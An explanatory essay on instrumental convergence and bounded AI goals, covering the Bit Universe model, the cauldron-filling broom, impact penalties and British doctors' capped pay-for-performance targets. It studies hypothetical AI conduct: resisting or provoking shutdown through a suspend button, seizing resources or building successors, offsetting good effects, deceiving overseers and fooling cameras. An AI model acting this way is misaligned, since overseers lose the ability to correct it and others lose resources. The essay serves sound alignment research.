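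For system designers, the most useful consequence of the distinction may be that a crude list of things to leave alone could be enough when existing resources can satisfy the goal, even if the list gives those things too little weight. When the goal needs more resources, the list has to get the weights right.

Habit can also determine where an agent gets its energy. A system that has learned to do jobs the way people do them will probably use the same sources they do, and most people don't tear down a house for firewood when they already have logs. But this behaviour would come from the system's training, and its goal doesn't guarantee it. Turner and Tadepalli studied decision rules ranging from optimal to random and found that many of them tend towards seeking power. Their analysis depends on whether changing the objective can redirect the rule towards a different outcome, which doesn't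 require the agent to be a perfect maximiser.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a related worry about *satisficing*, an idea they trace to a 1956 paper by Herbert Simon, in which an agent carries out any plan that passes a certain threshold. Building a second, powerful agent to work on the problem would also pass the threshold. In the example, the agent with a target of 8 could create a successor that maximises ones everywhere, and the original agent would still get a perfect score as long as region a ended with 8 ones.

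*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers a way to relate both cases to instrumental convergence in general. Tarsney considers agents with randomly generated goals that choose between two positions. He grades convergence by how reliably they pick the more powerful one. It is *weak* if they are at least as likely to pick it as the other, *strict* if they are more likely to, and *absolute* if they are practically certain to. In his simplest definition of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same prospects and some additional ones. Convergence is then strict but not absolute, because the additional prospects never hurt but are useless for some goals, and an agent with such a goal chooses at random. The agent with a target of 8 is likewise indifferent to h.

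Tarsney also points out that agents will make sacrifices for power they can use. If one position improves an agent's prospects in every direction, almost any agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. The agent with a target of 8 wouldn't accept any risk for the bits in h. We can therefore test whether an agent's goal gives it an incentive to do something, or merely permits it, by checking whether the agent would still do it if it required a small sacrifice.

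His strongest result can't apply to this agent. It requires the new position to improve on every prospect the old one offered, whatever the agent's goal, but an agent that can already bring about some outcome with certainty has one prospect that can't be improved. If this agent had any doubt about getting its 8 ones, it would again have a use for more energy.

### "There is plenty elsewhere"

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that abundant resources in space wouldn't stop a powerful AI from taking Earth's as well. They are responding to a popular reason for optimism. Frank Tipler, for example, argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI might find it easier to cool its computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But to show that it would leave Earth alone, one has to show that stripping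 the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They doubt this, because a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds roughly 100 million joules more. Humans, who are much less capable than such an AI, already extract a surplus from the biosphere.

The reply is convincing for an agent that can always use more, but much weaker for a bounded one. The earlier example shows why if we add a slack region *c*, with ten bits that nobody needs, including the agent. With a target of k = 10 in region a, the agent needs four units of energy from outside, and c can supply all of them. The agent can now get a full score without h, so the third condition of Theorem 2 fails for h again.

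Now let the agent care about many regions containing fifty zeros between them, and want as many ones as possible. The ten bits in c are soon gone, and after that, every two bits from h still add one more 1 to the total. Four more spare regions like c would remove the incentive, because fifty units of energy are enough to flip fifty zeros. So whether "plenty elsewhere" is a good answer depends on how the agent's appetite compares with the supply. For a bounded task one can try to estimate both, whereas an open-ended objective will outgrow any supply. (The original Bit Universe leaves no room for Tipler's argument, because h is the only region its agent ignores and there is no other fuel that it could burn without giving something up.)

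Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a similar answer to the hope that AI systems would trade with people. Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades with the people in h if that is the best way to get resources from them, but it stops when force, or simply rearranging the region, would bring in far more. They think Waser's expectation is reasonable only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A bounded agent could have less reason to switch, since beyond a certain point extra resources are of no use to it.

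### How far the model reaches

The agent in the model always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say this comes close to assuming it knows everything, including the laws of physics, and that their results may reveal little about the plans a real, limited algorithm would find. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates such an agent to strip the same regions if it could work out how. The assumption also affects the bounded case. A perfect planner knows that two spare zeros are enough for k = 8, but a less capable one might fail to notice them and burn bits in h even though it has no incentive to.

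The model also separates its regions more sharply than nature does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no built-in boundaries. An action in region a can affect h only through the agent's resources, so the model leaves out most incidental damage. In a more realistic universe, an agent with a target of 8 that burned its own two zeros might also damage the neighbouring region, for example with smoke.

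The agent acts on the universe from outside, with no body or computer in any region, so the model can describe self-preservation only crudely, for instance by a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state. Other agents appear only as part of how regions respond, so people in h can't bargain, resist or switch the agent off unless the region's rules already include that behaviour.

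Tarsney adds that a theorem with such specific rules for regions and resources can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post that explains the paper, described instrumental convergence as proven. A commenter on the post made much the same point as Tarsney, arguing that instrumental convergence isn't a mathematical fact and can't be proven. In the commenter's view, one can only build toy models in which it happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter did expect it to appear in a wide class of toy models and to matter in the real world.

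Benson-Tilsen and Soares's practical conclusion is narrower than their claim about seizing all available resources. They call it untenable to build powerful agents "intended to autonomously have large effects on the world" that maximise goals missing part of what people value. They leave open two alternatives, which are to give the agent a goal that creates the right incentives towards the places where people live, or to build an agent that doesn't maximise.

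## Filling a cauldron: a finite goal pursued with unlimited effort

The agent with a target of eight ones had no use for its neighbours' energy because it was certain that its plan would work. Outside toy models, plans can fail, so an agent that tries to make success as likely as possible may want more resources even when its goal is small. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the cauldron overflows.

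*AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky, who works there, gave at Stanford University in 2016. In it, he gives the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom predicts the expected utility of each available action and picks one that scores high. The function seems harmless because it concerns a single cauldron. Yudkowsky contrasts it with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that took this law literally would have to optimise everything within its reach. Soares adds that the broom doesn't earn a point for each bucket either. If it did, it would have an obvious reason to overfill the cauldron.

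They say the broom floods the workshop anyway because its utility function omits most of what Mickey cares about, and because it maximises a probability that never quite reaches 1.

### What the broom's score leaves out

In his slides, Soares gives Mickey a longer function. Mickey also gets 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, but he loses 10 if the workshop floods, gains 0.2 if the result is funny and loses 1,000,000 if someone gets killed. The list ends with "and a whole lot more".

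Leaving these terms out doesn't always matter. Yudkowsky concedes in the MIRI talk that if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, the narrower function "might not be that much of a problem". Both functions rank full above empty, so the broom would do what Mickey wants. The omission becomes a problem when the broom is capable enough to have other options, such as pouring more water into a full cauldron. The broom's utility is 1 whether it pours once and stops or keeps pouring until the workshop floods, but Mickey's utility falls from 1 to −9 if the workshop floods.

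With this tie alone, the broom could cause a flood but would gain nothing by it, like the agent with a target of eight that could burn its neighbours' bits. The broom prefers the flood only if the extra water raises its score.

The flood is mostly incidental damage, because the broom has no use for a wet floor. The broom competes with Mickey for other things, such as buckets, water and the materials for more brooms. The flood still gets worse the harder the broom works, because every extra bucket leaves more water on the floor.

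### A probability that never reaches one

Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare. According to Soares, it will always look for ways to use them to make that probability slightly higher. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another round of pouring would raise the probability to 99.99% but flood the workshop, the broom will still pour, gaining 0.0009 while Mickey loses about 10.

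The two difficulties make each other worse. If the broom's function had included the 10-point penalty for a flood, the broom would never have flooded the room for a gain of 0.0009, though it might still have spent all night checking for leaks. If it hadn't cared about the last tenth of a percent, the missing terms would still have left it indifferent to a flood, but it would have had no reason to cause one.

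Mickey then tries to stop the broom and finds that it has made several others, because more brooms make a full cauldron slightly more likely. In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky considers adding a suspend button. The broom gets a utility of 1 for a full cauldron until somebody presses the button, and after that it gets 1 for shutting down safely. Shutting down is probably easier than keeping a cauldron full, so the broom can raise its expected utility by provoking Mickey into pressing the button. If shutting down were harder, the broom would try to keep him away from the button. A correction term can make the two expected utilities equal, but the broom then behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button connected.

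Bostrom had described the pursuit of certainty in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can always assign some probability to having imagined the paperclips or misremembered making them, so it may expect further checking to serve its goal better than stopping. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, even a goal of ten paperclips causes this problem. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense.

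Bostrom's AI may already have all its paperclips, so it uses additional resources only to check and correct its work. A deadline would limit this. If the AI has to make the paperclips by midnight, nothing it does afterward can change whether it succeeded, so further checks have no value to it. Before midnight it can still use everything it can get, but a short deadline leaves less time to acquire resources.

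Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the argument. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. They think it could probably find ways to spend extra energy making sure the car was red, and could build defences so that nobody ever painted it blue. The defences show why the missing deadline matters, since a car that only had to be red at noon would not need guarding afterwards.

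They also think that a real AI would have many preferences rather than one. People stop wanting more oxygen once they have enough, but somebody who also wants to improve the world always has more to do. Similarly, even one preference that an AI can't fully satisfy would give it a use for all remaining resources. This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. However, it concerns an AI with goals of its own, not one whose only goal is a bounded task.

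### Putting a price on effort

These arguments show that a maximiser can always use more resources, but not how much it would use if there were a penalty for using them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broom starts with a 10% chance of failure and each unit of resource it uses halves the remaining chance. After *r* units, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 2^(−r). A unit could be a bucket of water, an hour of somebody's help or a sensor to detect leaks.

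If units are free, every one of them helps a little, so the broom uses all it can get. (A real program might run out of digits first. A computer that stores the chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number rounds it to exactly 1 after 51 units. A designer can't count on that, because the program could store the chance of failure instead.)

If each unit the broom uses lowers its utility by 0.001, it stops at six. The sixth unit cuts the chance of failure from about 0.31% to 0.16%, which adds roughly 0.0016 of utility, but the seventh would add only 0.0008. If instead the designer says that a 99% chance of success is enough and the broom uses the fewest units that achieve it, it stops at four, because three units leave a 1.25% chance of failure and four leave 0.63%.

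| Rule | Units used | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise success, units are free | All available | Approaches 0 |
| Maximise success, each unit costs 0.001 | 6 | 0.16% |
| Maximise success, each unit costs 0.000001 | 16 | 0.00015% |
| Use the fewest units that give 99% | 4 | 0.63% |

The penalty on each unit of resources doesn't have to be accurate if each unit halves the risk of failure. Setting it a thousand times too low then raises the broom's use only from six units to sixteen. If the risk fell more slowly, as 0.1/(1 + r) for r units, the same error would raise its use from nine units to 315. A rough penalty therefore works well only if a few units remove nearly all the risk.

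A bigger weakness is that the penalty covers only the resources the designer thought to include, so it can shift the broom's effort onto those the designer forgot. Suppose each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001, ten hours of the neighbours' time carry none, and an hour reduces the risk as much as a bucket does. The broom uses all ten hours, which brings the chance of failure down to about 0.01%. It then uses no buckets, because the first would gain it only 0.00005, less than the penalty.

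A budget automatically limits an agent's use of electricity and rented computers, which it has to pay for, but not its use of a colleague's attention or of an idle machine it happens to have the password to.

### Good enough, by any means

The rule in the last row of the table selects the fewest units that reach 99%. A plain satisficer doesn't prefer fewer units, so it may use four or forty, or build the kind of powerful successor that worried Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

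A satisficer may also accept a plan to change itself. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, points out that it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and still meet its threshold. Because a satisficer places "no upper limit" on how much optimising it approves of, he says it is not *reflectively stable*, meaning that it may approve of changes that remove its own restraint. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in the book's online resources, makes the same point with the example of a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant to do all of his work from then on. His laziness would not stop him from creating the servant, and might even be his reason for doing it.

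How serious this is depends on which plans the agent considers first. Building a powerful new mind takes far more than four units of effort, so an agent that tries low-effort plans first will fill the cauldron long before it considers building one. But if a program can start a hundred copies of itself with one command, doing so may be one of its lowest-effort plans.

There also have to be enough spare resources to reach the threshold. If the cauldron has a crack and the initial chance of failure is 50%, a 99% chance of success takes six units instead of four. With the original cauldron, a 99.99% chance takes ten. If only five units are spare, either the crack or the higher threshold forces the broom to take something that other people need, even though the goal is still one full cauldron.

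Yudkowsky instead wants *mild optimization*. If the user asks for one pink car, the AI should paint one car, keep other effects small, and stop once it is doing both reasonably well. It should also refuse to build helpers that try harder than it does. He listed mild optimization as an open problem, along with getting the AI to ask its users before it takes over new resources or develops new technology for the job. Arbital lists the chance to consult users before and during a task as one reason an AI built for tasks might be safer than one with open-ended plans.

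### Would it risk the task for a little more certainty?

One reply to the certainty argument is that the broom would not do anything drastic even if it is a maximiser. Suppose the broom is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full and could try to seize the village well. If the attempt succeeds, the cauldron is certain to be full. If it fails, the villagers destroy the broom and the task fails. Trying to seize the well then raises the broom's expected utility only if the attempt has more than a 99.9% chance of success.

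If seizing the well would raise the payoff of an agent with an open-ended objective a thousandfold, the attempt is worth making as long as its chance of success exceeds about 0.1%. This agent would try a plan that fails half the time, which the broom would reject. A bounded goal therefore offers some protection, even when a maximiser pursues it. The protection grows as the broom gets better at its ordinary job. After twenty units, the broom's chance of success is about 99.99999%, and seizing the well would have to be more reliable than that to be worth attempting.

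Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* applies a related idea to AI systems that have developed unintended preferences in training. Some of these preferences are easy to satisfy. For example, if an AI wants a grader to give its answer a high score, the developers can give it one. The post recommends satisfying such preferences as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously and doing so doesn't make it much less useful or risk making it more ambitious. Refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. But the post warns that this is "not an indefinitely scalable solution" if such AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity.

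The broom's caution depends on failure doing it harm, but many failed grabs do none. The broom might try to borrow a neighbour's bucket at night, find the shed locked and go home with nothing lost. Suppose a grab works half the time, and a failed attempt makes the broom fail its task only if somebody notices. The grab is then worth trying if people notice fewer than about one failure in a thousand. The gain is never more than 0.001, but any gain is enough when using resources carries no penalty.

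The threat of being smashed also deters the broom least after the job is done. If the task is to fill the cauldron once, and the broom does so before going after the well, the villagers can't undo its success by smashing it. Bostrom's AI begins its endless checks at this same stage.

A penalty on resource use helps most where deterrence fails. At 99.9%, the broom has at most 0.001 to gain, so a penalty of 0.001 on anything the grab uses is enough to rule it out. That leaves the grabs that are safe, easy and unpenalized. A system of ordinary ability may have few of these, and they may be small, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a great many. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that such an AI would have to give up a little to leave humanity alone, so it would need some reason to do it. The book adds that the AI might also see people as a threat because they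 could build a rival superintelligence. In that case, it would gain security from acting against them, whether or not it needed their resources.

### Charging for impact

An impact penalty is meant to count all of an AI's effects on the world against it, including effects on things the designer forgot. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The penalty on buckets was a simple case of this, with R equal to the number of buckets and μ equal to 0.001.

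They insist that *u* have an upper limit. Suppose *u* counts paperclips and taking over the world incurs a penalty of a million. The AI still scores higher by taking over if that yields more than a million extra paperclips. But if *u* can't exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0, any plan with a penalty above 1 scores worse than doing nothing. The AI should also be able to get close to the limit easily. So the penalty is a safeguard for bounded tasks but can't be relied on to restrain an open-ended objective.

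To measure R, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI can then compare what it expects if the signal arrives with what it expects if the gas blocks it. Any action moves some atoms, so the comparison uses broader facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

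Their simplest formula sets R to the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values. Taken literally, this means R could stay small even if an AI transformed the world. With billions of variables, each exact combination is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off, so if the transformation spread the probability over countless new combinations, no single probability would change much. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work as well. They also acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

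The designer still has to choose μ. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to something dangerous. In a small example, doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact, an ordinary plan has a *u* of 0.9 and an R of 1, and a drastic plan has a *u* of 1. If the drastic plan has an R of 100, the AI prefers the ordinary plan for every μ between about 0.001 and 0.9, which gives the designer plenty of room. If the measure barely distinguishes the plans and gives the drastic one an R of 1.05, the AI never chooses the ordinary plan. It does nothing until μ falls to about 0.95 and then carries out the drastic plan.

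They think there may be no safe setting in some cases. News that an AI had done anything useful might influence economic policy or the future of AI development, so even a modest success could count as a large impact.

In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky tries out some measures of his own, the first of which counts how many things an action disturbs. It works until the AI learns that, through gravity, everything it moves pulls on everything else. (He estimates that his hand accelerates the Moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared.) Every action then gets the same penalty because it disturbs everything, so the penalty no longer favours one plan over another. The measure would therefore constrain a smarter AI less than the one the designers tested it on.

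His next measure adds up how far each variable ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. This creates the problem of *offsetting*, in which the AI cancels out the good effects of its work to reduce its measured impact. If it cures a patient of cancer, the patient's survival counts as impact, so the AI can lower its penalty by making sure that the patient still dies, while keeping the points it earned for the cure. He also points out that the weather is chaotic, so any action may change next year's weather completely. An AI that expects every air molecule to end up somewhere else anyway has no reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere. It could also trick people into believing that it had done nothing.

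Some offsetting is welcome. A broom that mops up the water it spilled is also bringing the world closer to how it would have been otherwise. The penalty does not distinguish mopping the floor from letting the patient die, because doing so requires knowing what the task was for.

Armstrong and Levinstein deal with intended effects by exempting them from the penalty, R. For instance, the AI could send a message whose contents don't count towards R. They call the message an unsafe channel, since its contents are unrestricted while other routes of influence are blocked. A more ingenious scheme of theirs uses two AIs to aim a laser that deflects an asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its answer only for the case in which the other is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so each AI counts its answer as having little impact. Both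 are in fact on, and together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can move around and discover each other.

Even a good measure of impact could bring the original problem back. Yudkowsky notes that a low-impact AI would still try as hard as possible to push its impact towards zero. It might freeze everything within reach so nothing changes, or edit people's brains so they don't notice what it has done.

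### Whether language models refute the example

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted from the start that designers needed a formula for each of these problems. In comments on Yudkowsky's list, he proposed that people reject plans with huge side effects and that the AI learn from their judgments. He also described a robot that was supposed to put a block in a slot but placed it where it only looked right to the cameras. As he recalled, the researchers fixed the problem by giving the system the positions of the robot's joints. Christiano admitted that this case didn't capture the full difficulty.

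Language models later gave his side more evidence. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended instead of what he literally asked, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that telling a machine what people value was easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, and he didn't expect AIs of the near future to "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron or similar tasks. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had predicted AIs would fail to understand them.

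Rob Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on their main write-ups of the example, said that Barnett had misunderstood its purpose. It was meant to expose a gap in theory, because nobody could formally describe an optimiser that would reliably do the simple-sounding task of filling a bucket without major side effects. MIRI hoped that somebody would find this annoying enough to solve. The example was not about whether an actual machine could fill a bucket, and Bensinger suspected they would have used the same story even if deep learning had already managed it in 2016. He also noted that Soares had limited the argument to systems that are good enough at modelling their environment.

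Barnett wasn't persuaded. In his view, MIRI had said repeatedly that nobody knew how to get a general-purpose AI to do mundane jobs safely, and GPT-4 was roughly such an AI. He thought GPT-4 was smart enough to know what a shutdown would mean, but clumsy enough that if it wanted to prevent one, people would already have seen its failed attempts. He attributed the disagreement to MIRI's view that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility.

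Barnett's evidence is strongest on the omitted terms, because a model that infers without being told that Mickey wants a dry floor has filled in much of his longer list. The evidence is weaker on the pursuit of certainty, because nobody had shown that GPT-4 searched for actions to raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. The example is about what follows if a system does search in that way, so the existence of a system that doesn't cannot refute it. But such a system does make the example less relevant to everyday AI, because it shows that a machine can do a wide range of useful jobs without working like the broom.

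Yudkowsky argues that more advanced systems would come to resemble maximisers. In the MIRI talk, he imagines somebody who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and who therefore keeps paying for rides around the circle. An agent that avoids all such waste behaves as if it had a utility function, but this doesn't settle which function it has. The broom that stops after six units because its utility function penalises effort is just as consistent as the one that never stops.

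Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent answer, about training, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that developers could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy, easily satisfied person, but predict that the laziness wouldn't last in an AI capable of developing miracle cures. They argue that pushing towards a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. They present this as a lesson from past research on the problem, but it is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet.

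Their commercial argument is easier to check. *Can we just make it lazy?* says that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, and *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* describes a tension between passivity and usefulness. They cite o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an early example of a tenacious agent. Customers pay for agents that keep working on hard problems. If developers reward that persistence, GPT-4's readiness to stop in 2023 is weak evidence about later systems that have learned to keep going.

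## British family doctors paid to reach capped targets

Developers who reward an AI agent for persistence may also change how much attention it gives to whatever they don't reward. Employers run the same risk with people, and economists worked out when to expect it decades before such agents existed. One large test began in 2004, when the British government started paying family doctors to reach capped targets. Researchers measured both the care that earned payments and some of the care that didn't.

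### Paying for one of two duties

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers bonuses for good test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that much depends on whether teaching what is tested makes it harder or easier to teach the rest. Two duties are *substitutes* if doing more of one makes it harder to put an additional hour into the other, and *complements* if it makes that hour easier. A bonus for one duty reduces effort on a substitute and increases effort on a complement.

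In an example with invented numbers, a doctor spends *t₁* hours a week on blood pressure checks and *t₂* hours listening to patients' worries. Her burden, net of the satisfaction she gets from the work, is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ct₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂), where *m* is the satisfaction from each hour of work and *c* is the effect of time spent on one duty on the burden of the other. If m equals 4(1 + c), she gives each duty four hours without any bonus. For any t₁, her best choice is t₂ = m − ct₁, so if c is ½, each additional hour of checks takes half an hour from listening.

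Now her employer offers a bonus of 3 for each hour of checks, first without a limit and then with a cap of six hours.

| How the duties combine | Hours without bonus (checks, listening) | Bonus without cap | Bonus capped at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (c = ½) | 4, 4 | 8, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Independent (c = 0) | 4, 4 | 7, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Complements (c = −½) | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 6, 5 |

When the duties are substitutes, the cap halves the loss of listening time but doesn't prevent it, because the doctor still has to find two more hours for checks. A cap at four hours would prevent the loss, but it would also pay her for checks she already does. If the practice spent some of the bonus on a nurse to do the two additional hours, the doctor could keep spending four hours on checks and four on listening.

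Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case, where the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention he gives his tasks. (The recommender's single shared budget creates a similar conflict.) In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, moves all his attention to punctuality, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. This works because the builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so he is willing to follow the owner's wishes. He is as indifferent as the Bit Universe agent with a target of eight.

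### Points up to a threshold

The Quality and Outcomes Framework made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on their performance, as Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*. It began with 76 clinical indicators, covering ten chronic conditions, and 70 more about organisation and patients' experience. Most of the clinical indicators rewarded processes, such as measuring blood pressure or giving a treatment, but ten rewarded results, such as controlling blood pressure.

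Sutton, Elder and colleagues (2008), in *Record rewards*, describe the payment rules for the first two years. A practice could earn up to 1,050 points, each worth £75 to an average practice in the first year and £125 in the second. It began earning points for an indicator once it had covered 25% of the relevant patients and earned no more above an upper threshold, which was 90% for most of the recording tasks in the study. A practice with 200 eligible diabetic patients would therefore earn the maximum for recording 180 blood pressures and nothing more for the other 20. Practices could also exclude patients from the calculation if the treatment was inappropriate for them or they refused it.

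So each indicator was a bounded task, with a finite list of patients, a period for doing the work and a level that counted as complete. Doran and colleagues report that in the first year most practices exceeded this level, the maximum threshold, for most of the paid indicators. But the work had to be repeated, because most of the records that Sutton and colleagues examined counted only if they were less than fifteen months old.

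### Care that earned no points

Doran and colleagues examined the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to find out whether doctors neglected other work. They selected 42 of 428 possible indicators of good care, 23 of which the scheme paid for. For each one, they projected the trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared it with what practices achieved in the first and third years of the scheme. They analysed measurement, such as testing cholesterol, separately from prescribing. The table gives the average difference from the projected trend, in percentage points.

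| Type of care | First year (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, paid | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement, unpaid | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, paid | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unpaid | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The first-year differences for unpaid care were too small to distinguish from chance. By the third year, seven of the nine unpaid measurement indicators and four of the ten unpaid prescribing indicators were significantly below their trends.

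Care that the scheme didn't pay for still improved. Practices had recorded the blood glucose of 46% of patients with high blood pressure in 2002–03 and of 78% in 2006–07, but would have reached 91% if the earlier trend had continued. Whether those patients lost anything depends on whether practices would have kept improving that fast without the scheme. The scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare.

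Wharam, Serumaga and Soumerai pressed this objection in an online reply to the study (BMJ 2011). They argued that three years of earlier data were too few and that improvement would probably have levelled off anyway. They added that doctors might have come to see the paid activities as more important, or have documented them more carefully. Doran and colleagues answered that their projections did flatten as scores rose and had fitted the earlier years very well. They said that careless record-keeping couldn't explain missing tests, because laboratory results mostly reach practices' computers electronically. They also thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities just when the payments began.

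A family doctor who had worked under the scheme complained in another reply that the unpaid indicators were "a motley collection of things". He saw no reason to take the blood pressure of a young man with a muscle injury. He was usually running late, and would rather advise the patient on how to lift things safely, which nobody recorded. His reply makes the fall in some unpaid indicators look less worrying, but he also describes choosing between tasks because he was short of time.

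Unpaid care fell behind after the first year, even though most practices had already passed the thresholds by then and had nothing more to gain from further improvement. A cap frees time only if staying at it takes less work than reaching it, and these practices had to repeat most of their measurements every year or so. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices may have concentrated on patients who brought in rewards. They also mention that prompts about the paid indicators appeared on doctors' screens during consultations, where they would compete for the doctor's attention.

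### When paid work helps unpaid work

Sutton and colleagues, however, found that the scheme also increased the recording of items it didn't pay for. They used records from 315 Scottish practices up to 2005–06 to study five routine items: blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, alcohol and body mass index. The scheme paid for different items depending on the patient's illness. Among patients with the targeted illnesses, it raised the recording of paid items by an estimated 19.9 percentage points and of unpaid items by 10.9. In the 2010 version of *Record rewards*, they report "no obvious evidence of effort diversion". They put the average payment at £50 per additional paid record, or £25 per additional record when unpaid items are included.

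We would expect this from complements, since asking about alcohol takes only a moment once a nurse has called a patient in and opened the record to enter a blood pressure. The benefit may not reach patients whom nobody calls in. Steel, Maisey and colleagues (2007), in *Quality of clinical primary care and targeted incentive payments*, found that between 2003 and 2005 achievement rose from 75% to 91% on paid indicators and from 53% to 64% on unpaid indicators for the same illnesses. For osteoarthritis and depression, which the scheme didn't cover, it rose only from 35% to 36%. These are before-and-after figures, so part of the improvement may have been under way already.

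The distinction between covered and uncovered patients doesn't explain everything. High blood pressure was a covered illness, yet unpaid blood glucose tests for these patients were among the indicators that fell furthest behind in Doran and colleagues' study. Perhaps a blood test adds more work than a question about alcohol. The two studies also used different methods. Doran and colleagues compared each indicator with its own earlier trend, while Sutton and colleagues compared combinations of illness and item with one another. The size of the effect in Sutton and colleagues' study depended on how they modelled changes over time.

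The strongest evidence against crowding out comes from comparing practices at a cap with practices away from it. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, note that a practice exactly at the cap for one task barely adjusts its effort on that task when the payment for another task changes slightly. A practice away from the cap does adjust if the two tasks affect each other. For example, when a lower payment for diabetes tests leads practices to do fewer of them, practices away from the cap for asthma reviews will reduce their reviews relative to those at the cap if the tasks are complements, and increase them if the tasks are substitutes. Using this method on 2011 data, Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández found several pairs of complements and no substitutes.

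Their method needs a payment for both tasks, so it doesn't directly measure work that the scheme left out. They also studied a system that had had seven years to adjust. The number of nurses in family practices had risen steadily until 2009, and Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández warn that tasks can be substitutes while staff are scarce and become complements once practices have expanded. This could reconcile their result with the shortfall that Doran and colleagues found in 2006–07, when practices were still hiring. In another BMJ reply, a reader argued that the damage was small because health budgets were growing quickly, so practices could hire people for the new work without giving up the old. The reader expected tighter budgets to change that.

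Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies, but their only measure of the trend in care the programme didn't pay for was Doran and colleagues' 19 indicators. The median for these indicators was unchanged after one year and 1.9 points below trend after three. Ho and colleagues nevertheless think crowding out was probably more widespread, because staff in many interview studies said they gave less attention to unpaid care and to patients' own concerns. Patients also reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently.

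### After the payments stopped

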